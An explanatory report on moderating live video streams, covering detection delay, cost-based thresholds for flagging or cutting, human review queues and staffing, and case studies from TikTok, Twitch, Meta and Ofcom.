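Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, compared the theory with real detectors on a related task, which was to raise an alarm as soon as a language model began to produce made-up content. The detectors monitored the model's output in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Itkin estimated that each token carried about 3.5 units of evidence. At that rate, if the operator allows one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay is about 1.3 tokens.

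The fastest detector took 11.5 tokens to raise an alarm and caught only 24% of the invented passages. Those passages averaged about 11 tokens, so a typical one had ended before the alarm. Most of the shortfall came from compressing 33 measurements into one score, which carried only 0.78 units per token. Rescaling the score didn't help because it added no information. An operator using the formula should measure D from its own system's scores and expect a figure well below the one calculated from the raw signals.

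Evidence from a live stream is also repetitive. Suppose a detector mistakes a loop of background music for shouting and adds 0.7 units to its total every second. After 20 seconds the total is 14 and the alarm sounds, although the system has counted one mistake 20 times. Neighbouring scores in Itkin's detector had a correlation of 0.94, so each one largely repeated the last.

Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent observations in 1998, as Tartakovsky and colleagues explain. Each new observation should count only for the evidence it adds to the earlier ones, so the tenth second of the same music should add almost nothing. If D is the long-run evidence per observation, the h/D estimate still holds when false alarms are very rare. Calculating this evidence usually takes a lot of computation, so Lai proposed limiting the calculation to a recent window. A simpler precaution is to run the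 detector on many hours of harmless recordings and set h by counting the false alarms, without relying on e^h.

The standard method also requires the operator to know in advance what a violation looks like, which it often doesn't. Flynn and Yoo propose comparing the stream with a library of normal examples instead. In their example of a change in variability, this version took 25 observations after the change to detect it, compared with 12 for the standard method, although each figure comes from a single run.

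The theory also assumes that a violation continues once it has begun. That is roughly true of a pirated football match or a long campaign of abuse, but a half-second slur gives the system only one chance to detect it. Going from zero to 13.8 in a single observation would require evidence a million times more likely under a violation than in a harmless stream. For single words, an operator has to choose between accepting many more false alarms and missing most of the violations.

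### When more seconds settle nothing

Extra evidence does resolve some disagreements between people. For *MuSeD* (2025), a collection of 400 Spanish-language videos, two groups of annotators identified sexism first from the text, then from the sound, and then from the full video. Their agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In one group, kappa rose from 0.72 with the text to 0.82 with the sound and 0.83 with the full video. In the other, it rose from 0.72 to 0.74 and then to 0.85. Hearing the tone and seeing the pictures evidently helped annotators agree on cases that were unclear from the text.

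Other doubts remain even after people have seen the whole video. For *MexHat* (2026), a collection of 1,378 Mexican Spanish videos, two annotators judged each video for hate speech. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.42 when choosing between hateful, offensive and neither, and 0.51 for finer categories. Unclear instructions may explain part of the gap between the two collections, though their annotators also answered different questions. When the *MexHat* annotators disagreed, the researchers used the more severe label to get enough examples of each kind.

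Waiting doesn't help when two viewers agree on every word and differ only over whether the words are acceptable. Another ten seconds of the same speech is equally likely under both views, so D in the change-detection formula is zero and the running total never rises. The operator takes on the drawbacks of delay without any benefit.

Before waiting, an operator should therefore ask what could plausibly happen in the next few seconds that would change its decision under its own rule. The answers below are judgements.

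| What is unclear | What could settle it | How long to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Which word the speaker said | A repeat, or a second microphone | A few seconds |
| Whether a threat is aimed at real people | The next sentence, or the game on the screen | Until the delay runs out |
| Whether a slur is a quotation | The words just after it | A few seconds |
| Whether a channel is showing somebody else's film | Further matching clips | A minute or more |
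| Whether a familiar slogan is hateful | Usually nothing the speaker is about to add | No wait; apply the rule |

The wait needs a limit even when more evidence would help. StreamSense forces an answer after six deferrals. A moderation system needs a similar limit, because a streamer who learned that ambiguous content stays on air could keep an entire broadcast ambiguous.

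## Choosing between keeping, flagging and cutting

When the operator can't wait any longer, it has to act on the evidence it has, which is often a probability that the stream breaks the rules. A 30% chance could be enough to cut a stream that seems to show a shooting, but not one that seems to show a pirated film, because leaving up a shooting does much more harm.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the content breaks the rules, H the harm of showing it if it does, and C the cost of a wrong cut. If the operator keeps the content, the expected cost is p × H. If the operator cuts it, the cut is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Cutting is the better choice when

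p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C + H) > C, so the operator should cut when p is above C/(C + H).

If a miss and a wrong cut are equally bad, the system should cut when the probability of a violation is above 50%. If a miss is three times as bad, that limit falls to 25%, and if it is 20 times as bad, to about 5%. Only the ratio matters, so the operator doesn't have to measure the harm of a slur, just decide how many wrong cuts it would accept to prevent one miss.

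*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule. In one of its examples, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

In live video, the harm term H should include only harm that a cut can still prevent. Once viewers have heard a half-second slur, cutting the stream can only prevent a repeat. If the stream runs on a deliberate delay, a cut can stop the slur before viewers hear it. The same score can therefore justify cutting a delayed stream but not an undelayed one.

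The rule also requires p to be a real probability, and a model's raw score often isn't one. Suppose engineers train a model on clips, half of which break the rules, then run it on a platform where one clip in 100 does. In the training mix, a score of 90% means odds of nine to one that a clip breaks the rules. On the platform, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of even, so the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Elkan proves a formula for this correction, which assumes that violations look the same in both places and only their share changes.

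### Room for a flag

A flag usually prevents only part of the harm, but it also costs less than a cut when it is wrong. Let r be the share of the harm that the flag prevents, and F its cost when the content was allowed. The expected cost of flagging is then p × (1 − r) × H + (1 − p) × F. Comparing that with the cost of keeping gives the lower limit of the flagging band, and comparing it with the cost of cutting gives the upper one:

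- flag when p is above F/(F + rH);
- cut when p is above (C − F)/((C − F) + (1 − r)H).

Suppose missing a violation does 2 units of harm, a wrong cut does 1, and a wrong warning label does 0.1, and that a label prevents 40% of the harm from a real violation. The operator should keep the stream if the probability of a violation is below 11%, flag it between 11% and 43%, and cut it above that. Without the label, the operator would start cutting at 33%. The label therefore spares streams between 33% and 43% from a cut, but it also marks those between 11% and 33%, which the operator would otherwise have left alone.

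The band where flagging is the best choice exists only if F is less than r × C. If a flag prevents a tenth of the harm, it must cost less than a tenth as much as a wrong cut, or the operator does better without it. A flag may prevent only some of the harm. The warnings at Glastonbury, for example, did not protect viewers who kept watching and heard the chant.

Platforms often send the middle band to human reviewers instead. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe the usual practice, in which software removes posts whose expected harm is above a high limit, keeps those below a low one and sends the rest to reviewers. They object that fixed limits on expected harm ignore how much the harm varies. One kind of post may be almost always borderline, while another is nearly always harmless but occasionally terrible. Reviewers' time can be better spent on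 the second kind, even if its average harm is further from the borderline.

### Audience size and time left

If a violation will continue, as a pirated film will, its harm grows with the number of viewers and the minutes left. The harm of a wrong cut grows with them too, because viewers lose something they were allowed to watch. A wrong cut also does some harm that doesn't depend on the audience, such as leaving a mark on the streamer's record.

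In the invented figures below, each minute of forbidden content does 1 unit of harm per viewer. A wrong cut does the streamer a fixed 300 units of harm, plus 0.5 units for each minute that each viewer loses.

| Viewers | Minutes left | Harm of a miss | Cost of a wrong cut | Cut when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 310 | 94% |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 600 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,300 | 39% |
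| 1,000 | 60 | 60,000 | 30,300 | 34% |

For a small stream that is about to end, the operator should be nearly certain before it cuts. For large streams, the certainty required settles near 33%. The operator should not keep lowering it as more people join, because the harm from a wrong cut and the harm from leaving a harmful stream up then grow at the same rate.

Nobody knows how large a live stream's audience will become. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for content waiting for human review. It reports that LinkedIn has ranked such content by the probability of a violation alone, and that Meta has multiplied this probability by the views in the latest period. Another method multiplies it by the predicted number of future views, which can send reviewers to content that probably breaks no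 rule but might become hugely popular.

The proposed rule caps the predicted views, so that a single video that might go viral can't dominate the queue. In a simulation using the viewing histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, whose totals ranged from 18 views to 509 million, it reduced views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with the existing methods. The simulation used random violation probabilities and recorded videos, so the figure might not carry over to live streams.

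An operator can also leave a suspicious stream up but limit its audience by not recommending it to anyone new until a check is complete. In 2025 Ofcom proposed a similar duty for platforms not to recommend material that shows signs of being illegal until somebody has reviewed it.

### What the probability means in a dispute

Lykouris and Weng assume that a human reviewer can discover the true cost of a post. That is reasonable for a pirated film, but reviewers can agree on what a slogan says and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. When they disagree, the operator has to decide which event p is the probability of.

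The probability p could be a forecast of a ruling. A p of 30% would mean that the platform's appeals team or a regulator would find a breach in 30 of 100 similar cases. The operator can test this forecast against later rulings, and it gives a reason for the cut that the streamer can contest. But the forecast repeats any bias in past rulings, and a new slogan has no past rulings to learn from. Rulings can also cover more than one moment. The BBC's complaints unit condemned Bob Vylan's set as a whole but treated the chant on its own more leniently, so a forecast for the chant would have differed from a forecast for the set.

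The operator could instead define p as the share of viewers who object. In YouGov's poll about Elon Musk's gesture, 37% saw a Nazi salute. If a miss is twice as bad as a wrong cut, the threshold for cutting is 33%, so an operator using 37% as p would cut. An operator forecasting a ruling might set p much lower if it expected the reviewers to give Musk the benefit of the doubt.

The share of viewers who object to a clip measures disagreement in the audience rather than uncertainty about the clip. The formula still works, but it now weighs harm to the viewers who would be hurt against the loss to those who wanted to see the clip. The operator must then decide whether every objection counts equally. In the earlier invented example, nine of the ten viewers in the mocked group wanted a joke cut, along with 18 of the other 90. If the joke harms each objector by 2 units and a cut harms everyone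 else by 1, keeping it does 54 units of harm and cutting it does 73, so the joke stays. If the joke harms each of the nine objectors from the mocked group by 5 units instead, keeping it does 81 units of harm and the operator should cut it. No model can determine that 5, so the operator has to choose and defend it.

The forecast is the better basis for a cut, because an operator that stops a broadcast should be able to name the rule it expects a reviewer to apply. The share of people who would object suits a warning label, which tells people that many viewers find the content offensive. Software should record the two numbers separately. Otherwise, a score of 40% could mean either that the model can't recognize the words or that it recognizes them and predicts that 40% of people will object.

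### An example from TikTok's figures

Yew and colleagues report how many violations TikTok's classifier catches at five levels of precision, which is enough to work out the number of misses and wrong cuts at each level. The table assumes 1,000 violations and a cut for every alarm. A row is a better choice than the one above it if one miss is worse than the number of wrong cuts in its last column.

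| Precision | Violations caught | Wrong cuts | Worth loosening to if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 474 | 53 | – |
| 85% | 629 | 111 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 667 | 167 | 1.48 |
| 75% | 714 | 238 | 1.52 |
| 70% | 756 | 324 | 2.04 |

Lowering the threshold directly from 90% to 80% catches 193 more violations but makes 114 more wrong cuts. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 114/193, or about 0.59, times as harmful as a wrong cut.

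But an operator that compared only those two levels could overlook a better one. If a miss is 0.6 times as bad as a wrong cut, 80% precision is very slightly better than 90%, and 85% is clearly better than both. Most of the gain comes from going from 90% to 85%, which adds 214 alarms, of which 156 (73%) are right. Of the alarms added by going from 85% to 80%, only about 40% are right. The cost rule applies to these extra alarms. A threshold with 90% precision lets through many alarms that are much less than 90% certain, because precision is an average over everything above the threshold.

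TikTok's 90% threshold for automatic action is meant to avoid punishing too many innocent streamers. If nothing happened to streams below that threshold, this choice would make sense only when a miss did less than 0.38 times the harm of a wrong cut. But human moderators check detections in the 70% to 85% range, so many violations that the software leaves up are later removed. The violations in these figures are also largely unauthorised rebroadcasts, and it is plausible that missing one does fairly little harm. For real violence, a miss would surely do more harm than two wrong cuts, and even the 70% threshold could be too high.

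The figures come from labelled test clips. If violations are rarer in live traffic than in the test, the same threshold will produce more wrong cuts for each violation it catches.

Regulators sometimes explicitly accept a risk of more moderation errors in exchange for speed. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports on Ofcom's plan to make certain services prepare for crises, when illegal content may spread quickly. Ofcom recognised that moderators might make more errors when they have to balance speed against accuracy, but concluded that the measure was still proportionate to the risk to public safety.

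### From a warning to the end of the stream

An operator can take several actions, though so far this report has treated "cut" as a single action with a fixed loss. The table orders the actions by how much the audience loses.

| Action | What viewers still get | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Everything, after a notice | Labels harmless content as offensive |
| Reduced reach | Everything, if they find the stream | Costs the streamer new viewers, often without their knowledge |
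| Loss of advertising | Everything, without adverts | Costs the streamer and the platform income |
| Mute | The picture | Loses a few words |
| Blur | The sound and part of the picture | Hides something harmless |
| Wide shot | The sound and a distant picture | Loses detail |
| Removal of single segments | The stream with a gap | Loses a second or more, sometimes unnoticed |
| Pause | Nothing until the stream resumes | Interrupts everyone |
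| Termination | Nothing | Ends the event, and may count against the account |

The first three actions are flags, and the rest are cuts of different sizes. A streamer might order them differently, since losing an evening's advertising can hurt more than losing one muted word. A blur doesn't help with a chant. A wide shot needs a second camera or an operator who can zoom out, which a person streaming from a phone usually doesn't have.

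Since C depends on the action, so does the limit. Suppose hearing a slur does viewers 1 unit of harm. If muting an innocent second does 0.1 units, the operator should mute whenever p is above 9%. If wrongly ending the stream does 5 units, the operator should end it only when p is above 83%. Changing the action can therefore matter more than improving the model. But a low limit leads to many wrong mutes, and a streamer who lost a second of sound every minute would reasonably put the harm of each mute above 0.1.

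Ending a stream causes a loss even when the model is right. If a two-hour charity stream contains ten forbidden seconds, viewers lose the rest of the two hours. If D is that loss, the operator should end the stream only when p × H is greater than D + (1 − p) × C. With H at 3 and C at 1, a D of 1 raises the minimum p from 25% to 50%. If D is greater than H, ending the stream isn't justified even when the model is certain, and the operator has to find a smaller cut.

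According to Amazon Ads' *Twitch’s approach to brand safety, monetization, and brand suitability controls*, serious violations on Twitch count against an account for a year or more, the most serious never expire, and repeated violations in one category bring heavier penalties. A mistaken penalty can therefore make a later one harsher unless somebody corrects it.

Reversing a penalty also has drawbacks. Tubefilter (2025), a news site about online video, describes a 30-day Twitch ban that the platform lifted on the day it began. Users then called the ban system a "joke". Dan Clancy, Twitch's chief executive, said that bans are harder to judge for live content than for recordings, because streamers can't edit a live broadcast before people see it. This is a good reason to start with the mildest action that prevents the harm when a violation looks accidental.

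### Removing single segments

Platforms that detect something illegal in a live stream generally block the whole stream for everybody. Freeman extended Media over QUIC, a streaming protocol still in draft, so that viewers lose only the offending seconds. In the extended version, a relay server holds each short group of frames until a checking device approves it.

The viewer's app tells the relay which categories to filter, such as flashing lights, smoking or alcohol. Other devices or servers tell the relay which categories they can check, and each sends an approval for a category when a group contains none of that material. The relay passes on a group only when it has an approval for every category the viewer chose. The checks run at the same time, so the viewer waits only for the slowest one.

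The protocol has no message for rejection. If the relay has all the approvals for group 8 but not for group 7, it treats group 7 as rejected and skips it. This works as long as the checks finish in order. If a check on group 7 were slow and group 8 were approved first, viewers would miss harmless video.

In Freeman's test, filtering added a delay of about one second, the length of one group. When he introduced a flashing light into the camera feed, the filtered picture appeared to pause until the flashing stopped. Viewers who chose no filter would have no extra wait, which is an advantage over a deliberate delay for the whole audience. Because the server decides what each viewer receives, a platform could also block a scene for children and show it to adults.

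The method is harder to use for speech. TikTok's classifier needs 20-second clips, so removing what it flags would mean holding every clip for at least 20 seconds and losing all 20 seconds of any clip it flagged. A model that classified one-second segments would react faster but would often receive only part of a sentence.

The relay also skips groups without notifying the viewer. Removing a flashing light misleads nobody, but a gap in a speech can change what the speaker seems to mean. If a speaker quotes a slogan and then condemns it, removing a second of the condemnation may make the audience hear an endorsement. An operator that removes disputed speech this way should mark the gap, even with just a short tone.

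### Twitch's checks for advertisers

Withholding advertising is a flag that viewers hardly notice, so an operator can easily treat it as harmless. Grayson (2026) reports in *Twitch Is Using AI To Decide Which Streamers Can Make Money* that Clancy described such a system on a marketing podcast in September 2026. Twitch already transcribes its streams, and it now uses AI on the transcripts to judge whether a channel suits a particular brand and whether "something is happening that may not match a brand". If the content doesn't suit the brand, the brand's adverts don't run there.

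The system supplements the labels that streamers must apply themselves when they show sensitive but permitted material. Advertisers choose one of three tiers, each excluding more content than the last. Clancy said the labels were over 99% consistent, but that figure doesn't measure how often the transcript check is wrong. The Express Tribune's *Twitch faces criticism after CEO reveals that platform uses AI* (2026) reports that Twitch did not say which words, topics or behaviour can trigger it.

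Streamers reacted badly. JP McDaniel, a veteran of the platform, said the system was the reason his advertising income had dropped. LuminusRed, who performs as an animated character, feared that the AI would remove adverts because she is a lesbian, and said she had earned less in the past when she used tags such as "lesbian". Steven Spohn, a writer and streamer, said he and most creators he knows already clean up their language for sponsored streams and speak freely on the others. They could lose that choice if the AI checks every stream all the time.

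This evidence does not prove that the system makes many mistakes. McDaniel's income could have fallen for other reasons, and LuminusRed ran her own test before the announcement. Her worry is still plausible, because a transcript keeps a word like "lesbian" but loses much of the context, and some brands may prefer to avoid the subject. Twitch could address her worry by publishing how often the system withholds adverts from comparable streams with and without such words.

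Tubefilter's *Twitch CEO confirms political streamers are losing revenue* (2024) reports that Clancy acknowledged some streamers were earning less because brands avoided content flagged as political or socially sensitive. AT&T, JPMorgan Chase and Dunkin' had pulled all their adverts from the platform. Those departures help explain why Twitch checks so much. It could lose an advertiser's whole account by running an advert beside the wrong stream, but it loses only its share of one payment by wrongly withholding an advert.

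Here, H in the cost rule is the harm to an advertiser, and p is the chance that a brand would object to content that the platform's own rules allow. Twitch can reasonably let brands avoid such content. But a streamer who gets no notice can't correct a mistake or change the subject, so the flag harms them more than it needs to. Telling them which part of the stream lost the adverts would lower F without exposing any brand to content it wants to avoid.

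### When the person on screen is in danger

Sometimes a stream shows someone who may be about to harm themselves. The footage may distress viewers or encourage vulnerable people to do the same, which is a strong reason to cut. But viewers may be the only people who know the person needs help, and ending the stream may end the only contact anyone has with them.

A better detector doesn't solve this. If losing contact during a real danger would do more harm than letting the stream run, cutting is the worse choice even when the probability of danger is 100%, because the extra harm occurs exactly when the detector is right. Elkan shows that if the supposedly correct action has a worse outcome than the mistake, the best policy is the same at every probability.

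An operator could hide a stream from the public while a trained moderator keeps watching and can write to the streamer. Before hiding it, staff should ask whoever reported the stream whether they know the streamer or the streamer's location. If no moderator is available, hiding the stream would protect viewers but leave the streamer with no one watching or writing to them.

Samaritans, a British charity that supports people in distress, published guidelines for platforms in 2020 called *Managing self-harm and suicide content online*. They don't cover ending a live stream, but several of their principles apply. They recommend that platforms first review reports about users in urgent need of help, and use AI to prioritise reports and flag content for people to review. They treat closing an account as a last resort, since the account may be a user's only source of support. Automatically suspending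 a user after ending their stream would go against that principle when the user may be in crisis, so a platform's software should not apply the usual penalty in these cases. Any message to the person should be kind and brief, and say where they can get help at any hour.

The threshold for alerting a moderator should be very low. A false alarm takes a trained moderator a few minutes to check, so even a 1% chance of real danger justifies a look. Ofcom's 2025 proposals would require platforms to make it clear to staff when a user reports a live stream with a risk of imminent physical harm, and to have human moderators available at all times to act. According to the BBC's *Tech firms face demands to stop illegal content going viral*, the reporting duty would cover any service, not only the largest platforms, on which one user can stream to many and there is a risk of illegal activity.

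When the streamer is an attacker, however, the operator should cut the public feed at once and keep a copy for the police, because the audience is often part of the attacker's aim. A reporting button would not have been enough at Christchurch, where no user reported the stream while it was live.

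## Bringing in a person

A moderator who keeps watching a streamer in danger can talk to them, which a detector can't do. In most other cases, a person checks the detector's decision. TechIssuesToday, a technology news site, describes a live stream that YouTube took down under its firearms policy, citing a moment 1 minute and 23 seconds in. The streamer appears to have been holding a microphone, which anyone who looked at the picture would have seen in a second or two.

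Spotting other mistakes takes some knowledge of what a video is for. *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes how TikTok penalised one of the charity's educational videos and later reinstated it. Full Fact suspects that the software reacted to keywords or themes regardless of the video's purpose, though the charity can't see inside TikTok's system. Both stories come from people whose videos were affected, so they don't show how often software makes such mistakes.

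A person helps less when people disagree about what the content means. Experienced staff can follow a whole set, as at Glastonbury, and still have no rule for when to cut the broadcast.

Human moderation also harms some moderators' mental health. Yew and colleagues list this among its drawbacks, along with cost and inconsistent judgements.

### Seconds spent on the handover

Waiting for a human reviewer usually takes longer than deferring, where the model waits for more of the stream before deciding. The times below are for a platform that scores 20-second clips, as TikTok does. The first row is TikTok's average, the wait for a free reviewer comes from the staffing example further on, and the other times are assumptions.

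| Step | Takes | Time since the event |
|---|---|---|
| The clip fills up and the classifier scores it | 10.4 s | 10.4 s |
| The alert waits for a free reviewer | 3.4 s | 13.8 s |
| The reviewer opens the case and watches the clip | 25 s | 38.8 s |
| The reviewer looks at the live picture, checks the rule and decides | 20 s | 58.8 s |
| The stream stops on viewers' screens | 5 s | 63.8 s |

Without a reviewer, the stream would stop after about 15 seconds, so review adds 48 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a pirated film with an hour left to run. A half-second slur is already over by the time the reviewer acts, so the reviewer is deciding whether the stream should continue and whether the streamer deserves a penalty.

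Operators can shorten the 45 seconds the reviewer spends. Playing the clip at double speed saves ten seconds, and marking the suspect words in a transcript may save a few more. Trimming the clip is riskier, since the cut may remove the sentence that explains those words.

An operator can avoid the handover for a few events it knows to be risky by assigning someone before each event begins. A person who is already watching needs perhaps three seconds to react.

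### TikTok's review band

TikTok divides the work between software and people according to how reliable the detections are. The software acts alone above the threshold that gives 90% precision. Human moderators verify each detection in the band between 70% and 85% precision before TikTok acts on it. They also hear streamers' appeals.

The recall figures that Yew and colleagues published for the classifier show how many violations reach the moderators. The table assumes 1,000 violations, and I have rounded the counts.

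| Where the score falls | Alarms | Real violations | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 90% threshold | 526 | 474 | 90% |
| Between the 85% and 90% thresholds | 214 | 156 | 73% |
| Between the 70% and 85% thresholds | 340 | 127 | 37% |
| Below the 70% threshold | – | 244 | – |

Most alarms in the review band are false. Its name suggests that at least 70% are right, but the percentages in the name also count the very strong scores that never reach a person. Moderators would check 340 alarms, remove 127 violations and keep 213 innocent streams from being cut. A moderator who had learned to trust the software and approved every alarm would be wrong almost two times in three.

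Yew and colleagues don't explain what happens to alarms between 85% and 90%. Some other rule probably covers them, because otherwise 156 violations would stay up, more than the moderators find in their whole band. Sending these alarms to the moderators too would raise their workload by 63%.

The remaining 244 violations reach a person only if a viewer reports the stream or a later clip scores higher. This gap is less serious for a film, which runs through many later clips, than for a single remark.

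Ye and colleagues cite a disclosure of roughly 112 million removals in six months. Human reviewers were involved in 6.2% of them, which is about 7 million, or some 38,000 a day. These figures exclude everything that reviewers looked at and left alone.

Moderators verify a stream in the band before TikTok acts, so it stays up while it waits for review. This is sensible for rebroadcast football, where a few more minutes do limited harm and a wrong cut angers an innocent streamer, but dangerous when someone on screen is at risk.

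### Fifteen minutes in August

On 4 August 2026 the celebrity blogger Perez Hilton appeared to harm himself during a TikTok live stream from his home in Miami. In a statement quoted by Wells (2026) in *TikTok blames 'error' that allowed Perez Hilton livestream to continue*, TikTok said its automated systems identified the stream "within minutes" and sent it to the company's US moderation team, but a "moderator error" delayed its removal. The public could still watch the stream during the review.

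TikTok said the broadcast lasted around 15 minutes, half as long as some users had guessed, and would not explain the error, according to Thred's *How TikTok failed to take down Perez Hilton's livestream*. The company alerted law enforcement, and several people called the emergency services. Deputies reached Hilton, and he went to hospital. His family later said he was able to communicate. Fox Business' *TikTok says moderator error delayed removal of Perez Hilton's livestream* (2026) adds that TikTok removed several later streams within 90 seconds and banned the account.

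On this account, the software worked as intended. If the alert went out in the third minute, the remaining 12 minutes were 16 times as long as the 45 seconds allowed for a review in the example above. A faster or more accurate detector would have shortened that delay very little.

The right safeguard depends on what went wrong. If the moderator opened the alert and wrongly closed it, TikTok needs a second person to check closed alerts about danger to life. If the alert sat in a queue, or went to someone who had stepped away, a timer that passed it to somebody else would have been enough. TikTok hasn't disclosed which error occurred or what it has changed since, so outsiders can't judge whether the same thing could happen again.

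The 90-second removals suggest that the handover can be quick once staff know about an account, although software may have made some of those decisions alone. They also show that Hilton could start streaming again. Thred reports that the error delayed both the removal of the stream and the blocking of his account. A temporary hold on going live would have prevented new broadcasts without closing the account.

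### How many reviewers

Suppose a platform carries 10,000 streams at once, and its software sends a person one alert per stream every ten hours. With 20-second clips, that is one clip in 1,800, or 1,000 alerts an hour across the platform. At 45 seconds each, those alerts take 12.5 hours to review, so the platform needs 12.5 reviewers working without pause, or 16 if they are to be busy 80% of the time.

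The spare 20% is useful because alerts arrive in bunches. Telephone engineers use a formula called Erlang C to calculate the average wait when calls arrive at random and vary in length. Applied to the example, it gives these results.

| Reviewers on duty | Time busy | Alerts that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 96% | 85% | 76 s |
| 14 | 89% | 59% | 18 s |
| 15 | 83% | 40% | 7 s |
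| 16 | 78% | 26% | 3.4 s |

Three more reviewers cut the average wait from 76 seconds to about 3 seconds. Covering 16 desks around the clock takes 2,688 hours a week, or about 67 people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and sickness.

Covering more languages raises the number of reviewers further, because a reviewer can't judge speech they don't understand. If the alerts fall evenly into ten languages with a separate team for each, every team needs three reviewers to keep the average wait near four seconds, or 30 in all. Ye and colleagues' models handle more than 100 languages. A reviewer for a language that produced 1% of the alerts would have seven and a half minutes of work an hour, and few companies will pay someone to sit idle for the rest. Streams in small languages are therefore likely to be judged by software alone, or by a reviewer working from a translation.

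A sudden rise in alerts does the most damage. If alerts rise by half to 1,500 an hour during a riot or an election night, 16 reviewers can clear only 1,280 of them. After one hour, 220 alerts are waiting, and a new one has to wait about ten minutes. An operator can't hire enough reviewers in an evening to keep up, but it can put alerts about danger to life in a separate queue that reviewers always empty first, and raise the threshold for sending them possible copyright cases.

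### When nobody answers in time

Every review queue needs a default action that takes effect if nobody has decided by a set time. If the operator hasn't chosen one, the stream usually stays up.

An alert that no reviewer answers is as likely to be right as it was when the software sent it, so the operator should do what it would have done without reviewers. TikTok's review band had 127 real violations and 213 false alarms, so cutting a stream there is better than keeping it only if missing a violation does more than about 1.7 times the harm of a wrong cut. A pirated film and a shooting probably fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so a single default for the whole queue would be wrong for one of them.

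If 100 such alerts each wait ten minutes for a reviewer, keeping the streams live by default lets 37 of them show forbidden content for a total of 370 minutes, while pausing them by default takes a total of 630 minutes from 63 innocent streamers. Withholding recommendations while an alert waits limits the damage when the audience is growing quickly, but doesn't protect the viewers already watching.

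The defaults can also tighten as time passes. These are suggestions for a platform without a deliberate delay.

| What the alert is about | At once | No answer after one minute | No answer after five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film or match on the wrong channel | Keep | Keep | Stop recommending |
| Abuse of a person or group | Keep | Add a warning | Stop recommending |
| An attack in progress | Cut the public feed and call a reviewer | Call a supervisor | Leave the feed off |
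| A streamer in danger | Stop recommending and call a trained moderator | Call a second moderator | Call a supervisor and the emergency services |

In the last row, the timer calls people in and leaves the stream visible so that viewers can still get help. This works only if somebody is on duty.

People who know what happens to a stream when an alert goes unanswered can exploit that default. If the stream is cut, a streamer's enemies can file thousands of reports to overwhelm the reviewers and get it taken down. If the stream stays up, someone planning a forbidden broadcast can flood the queue to keep it on air. Basing the default on the software's score and the kind of harm, rather than the number of reports, removes much of the incentive to do this.

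### Who may cut

In broadcasting, the harder question is often whose permission the operator needs to cut the feed. At Glastonbury, the director general heard about the chant only after the set had ended. Asking a senior manager takes minutes, but a short broadcast delay gives the operator only seconds to decide.

I would let the person watching cut the feed without asking, and let only a senior editor restore it. If cutting needs permission, the feed stays up whenever nobody answers the phone. The person must also know that the company will defend a cut that followed the written rule, even if the press criticizes it, or they will phone for permission anyway.

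One nervous junior could cut off a concert for everyone watching, and viewers can't get those minutes back. Limiting the junior's powers would address much of this objection. The junior could freely mute the sound or switch to the wide shot, but a full cut would lapse after two minutes unless a second person confirmed it.

Platforms can apply the same idea by audience size. A second review takes 45 seconds of work whether ten people are watching or 100,000, but a mistake does far more harm with the larger audience. Large streams should therefore get two reviewers. Both should work at the same time, because a delay in catching a harmful stream also does more damage when more people are watching.

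### Meta's change from reviewers to AI

In 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, instead cut human moderation jobs and gave more of the work to AI systems. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays what employees told the Guardian that November. They described "skeleton teams", some with two-thirds or half of their former staff, and software that misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed.

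Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more real violations. Both kinds of error fell in those tests, which a company can't achieve by moving a threshold.

Both accounts can be true. For example, human reviewers might wrongly remove 100 posts, 80 of them plain cases and 20 that depend on irony or local slang. Software that wrongly removed 47 plain cases and 40 subtle ones would make 13% fewer mistakes, but twice as many of the kind that employees complain about. Meta's averages have no breakdown by language or difficulty, so this remains possible.

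Each side also has reasons for its view. Employees hear about the cases that went wrong, and their colleagues have lost jobs. Meta has a lot of money at stake in the change and chose which results to publish. The human reviewers it uses for comparison may not set a high standard, since Meta has long outsourced much of this work, and its former partner in Kenya was accused of mistreating badly paid staff.

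Meta's figures are decent evidence for letting software handle the clear cases, and the argument is stronger for live video because software answers in seconds. They don't show that a platform can do without reviewers, because they compare software with people, while an operator with a review band is choosing between software alone and software plus people on the cases it finds hardest. Staff cuts reduce the number of those cases that people can review. If the example platform went from 16 reviewers to 11, they could clear 880 of the 1,000 alerts each hour, and the queue would grow by 120 an hour until many cases were decided by default.

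### The British rules on live-stream moderators

In proposals published on 30 June 2025, the British regulator Ofcom called for round-the-clock human moderators, the most direct attempt to guarantee that somebody is on duty.

Ofcom brought forward two other measures from its 2025 proposals, one of which covers crises. It published its decision on that measure on 9 June 2026 in *Crisis response protocol* (2026). The amended codes came into force on 2 November, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running summary by the law firm Reed Smith. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the codes oblige certain services to keep contingency arrangements for periods of heightened risk. Those arrangements would apply to a sudden queue of 220 alerts.

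Ofcom announced its decisions on the remaining proposals on 16 November 2026, in *Online Safety* (2026). The announcement lists detection of child abuse images and terrorist content, bans and other sanctions for users, and the removal of illegal content from children's recommendations. It doesn't mention live-stream moderators, so it leaves unclear whether Ofcom adopted, changed or dropped that proposal. Ofcom also published tables of its decisions and the services each one covers, which an operator should check before planning its rota. Either way, the measure was not in force on that date, because everything in the November statement still had to go through Parliament.

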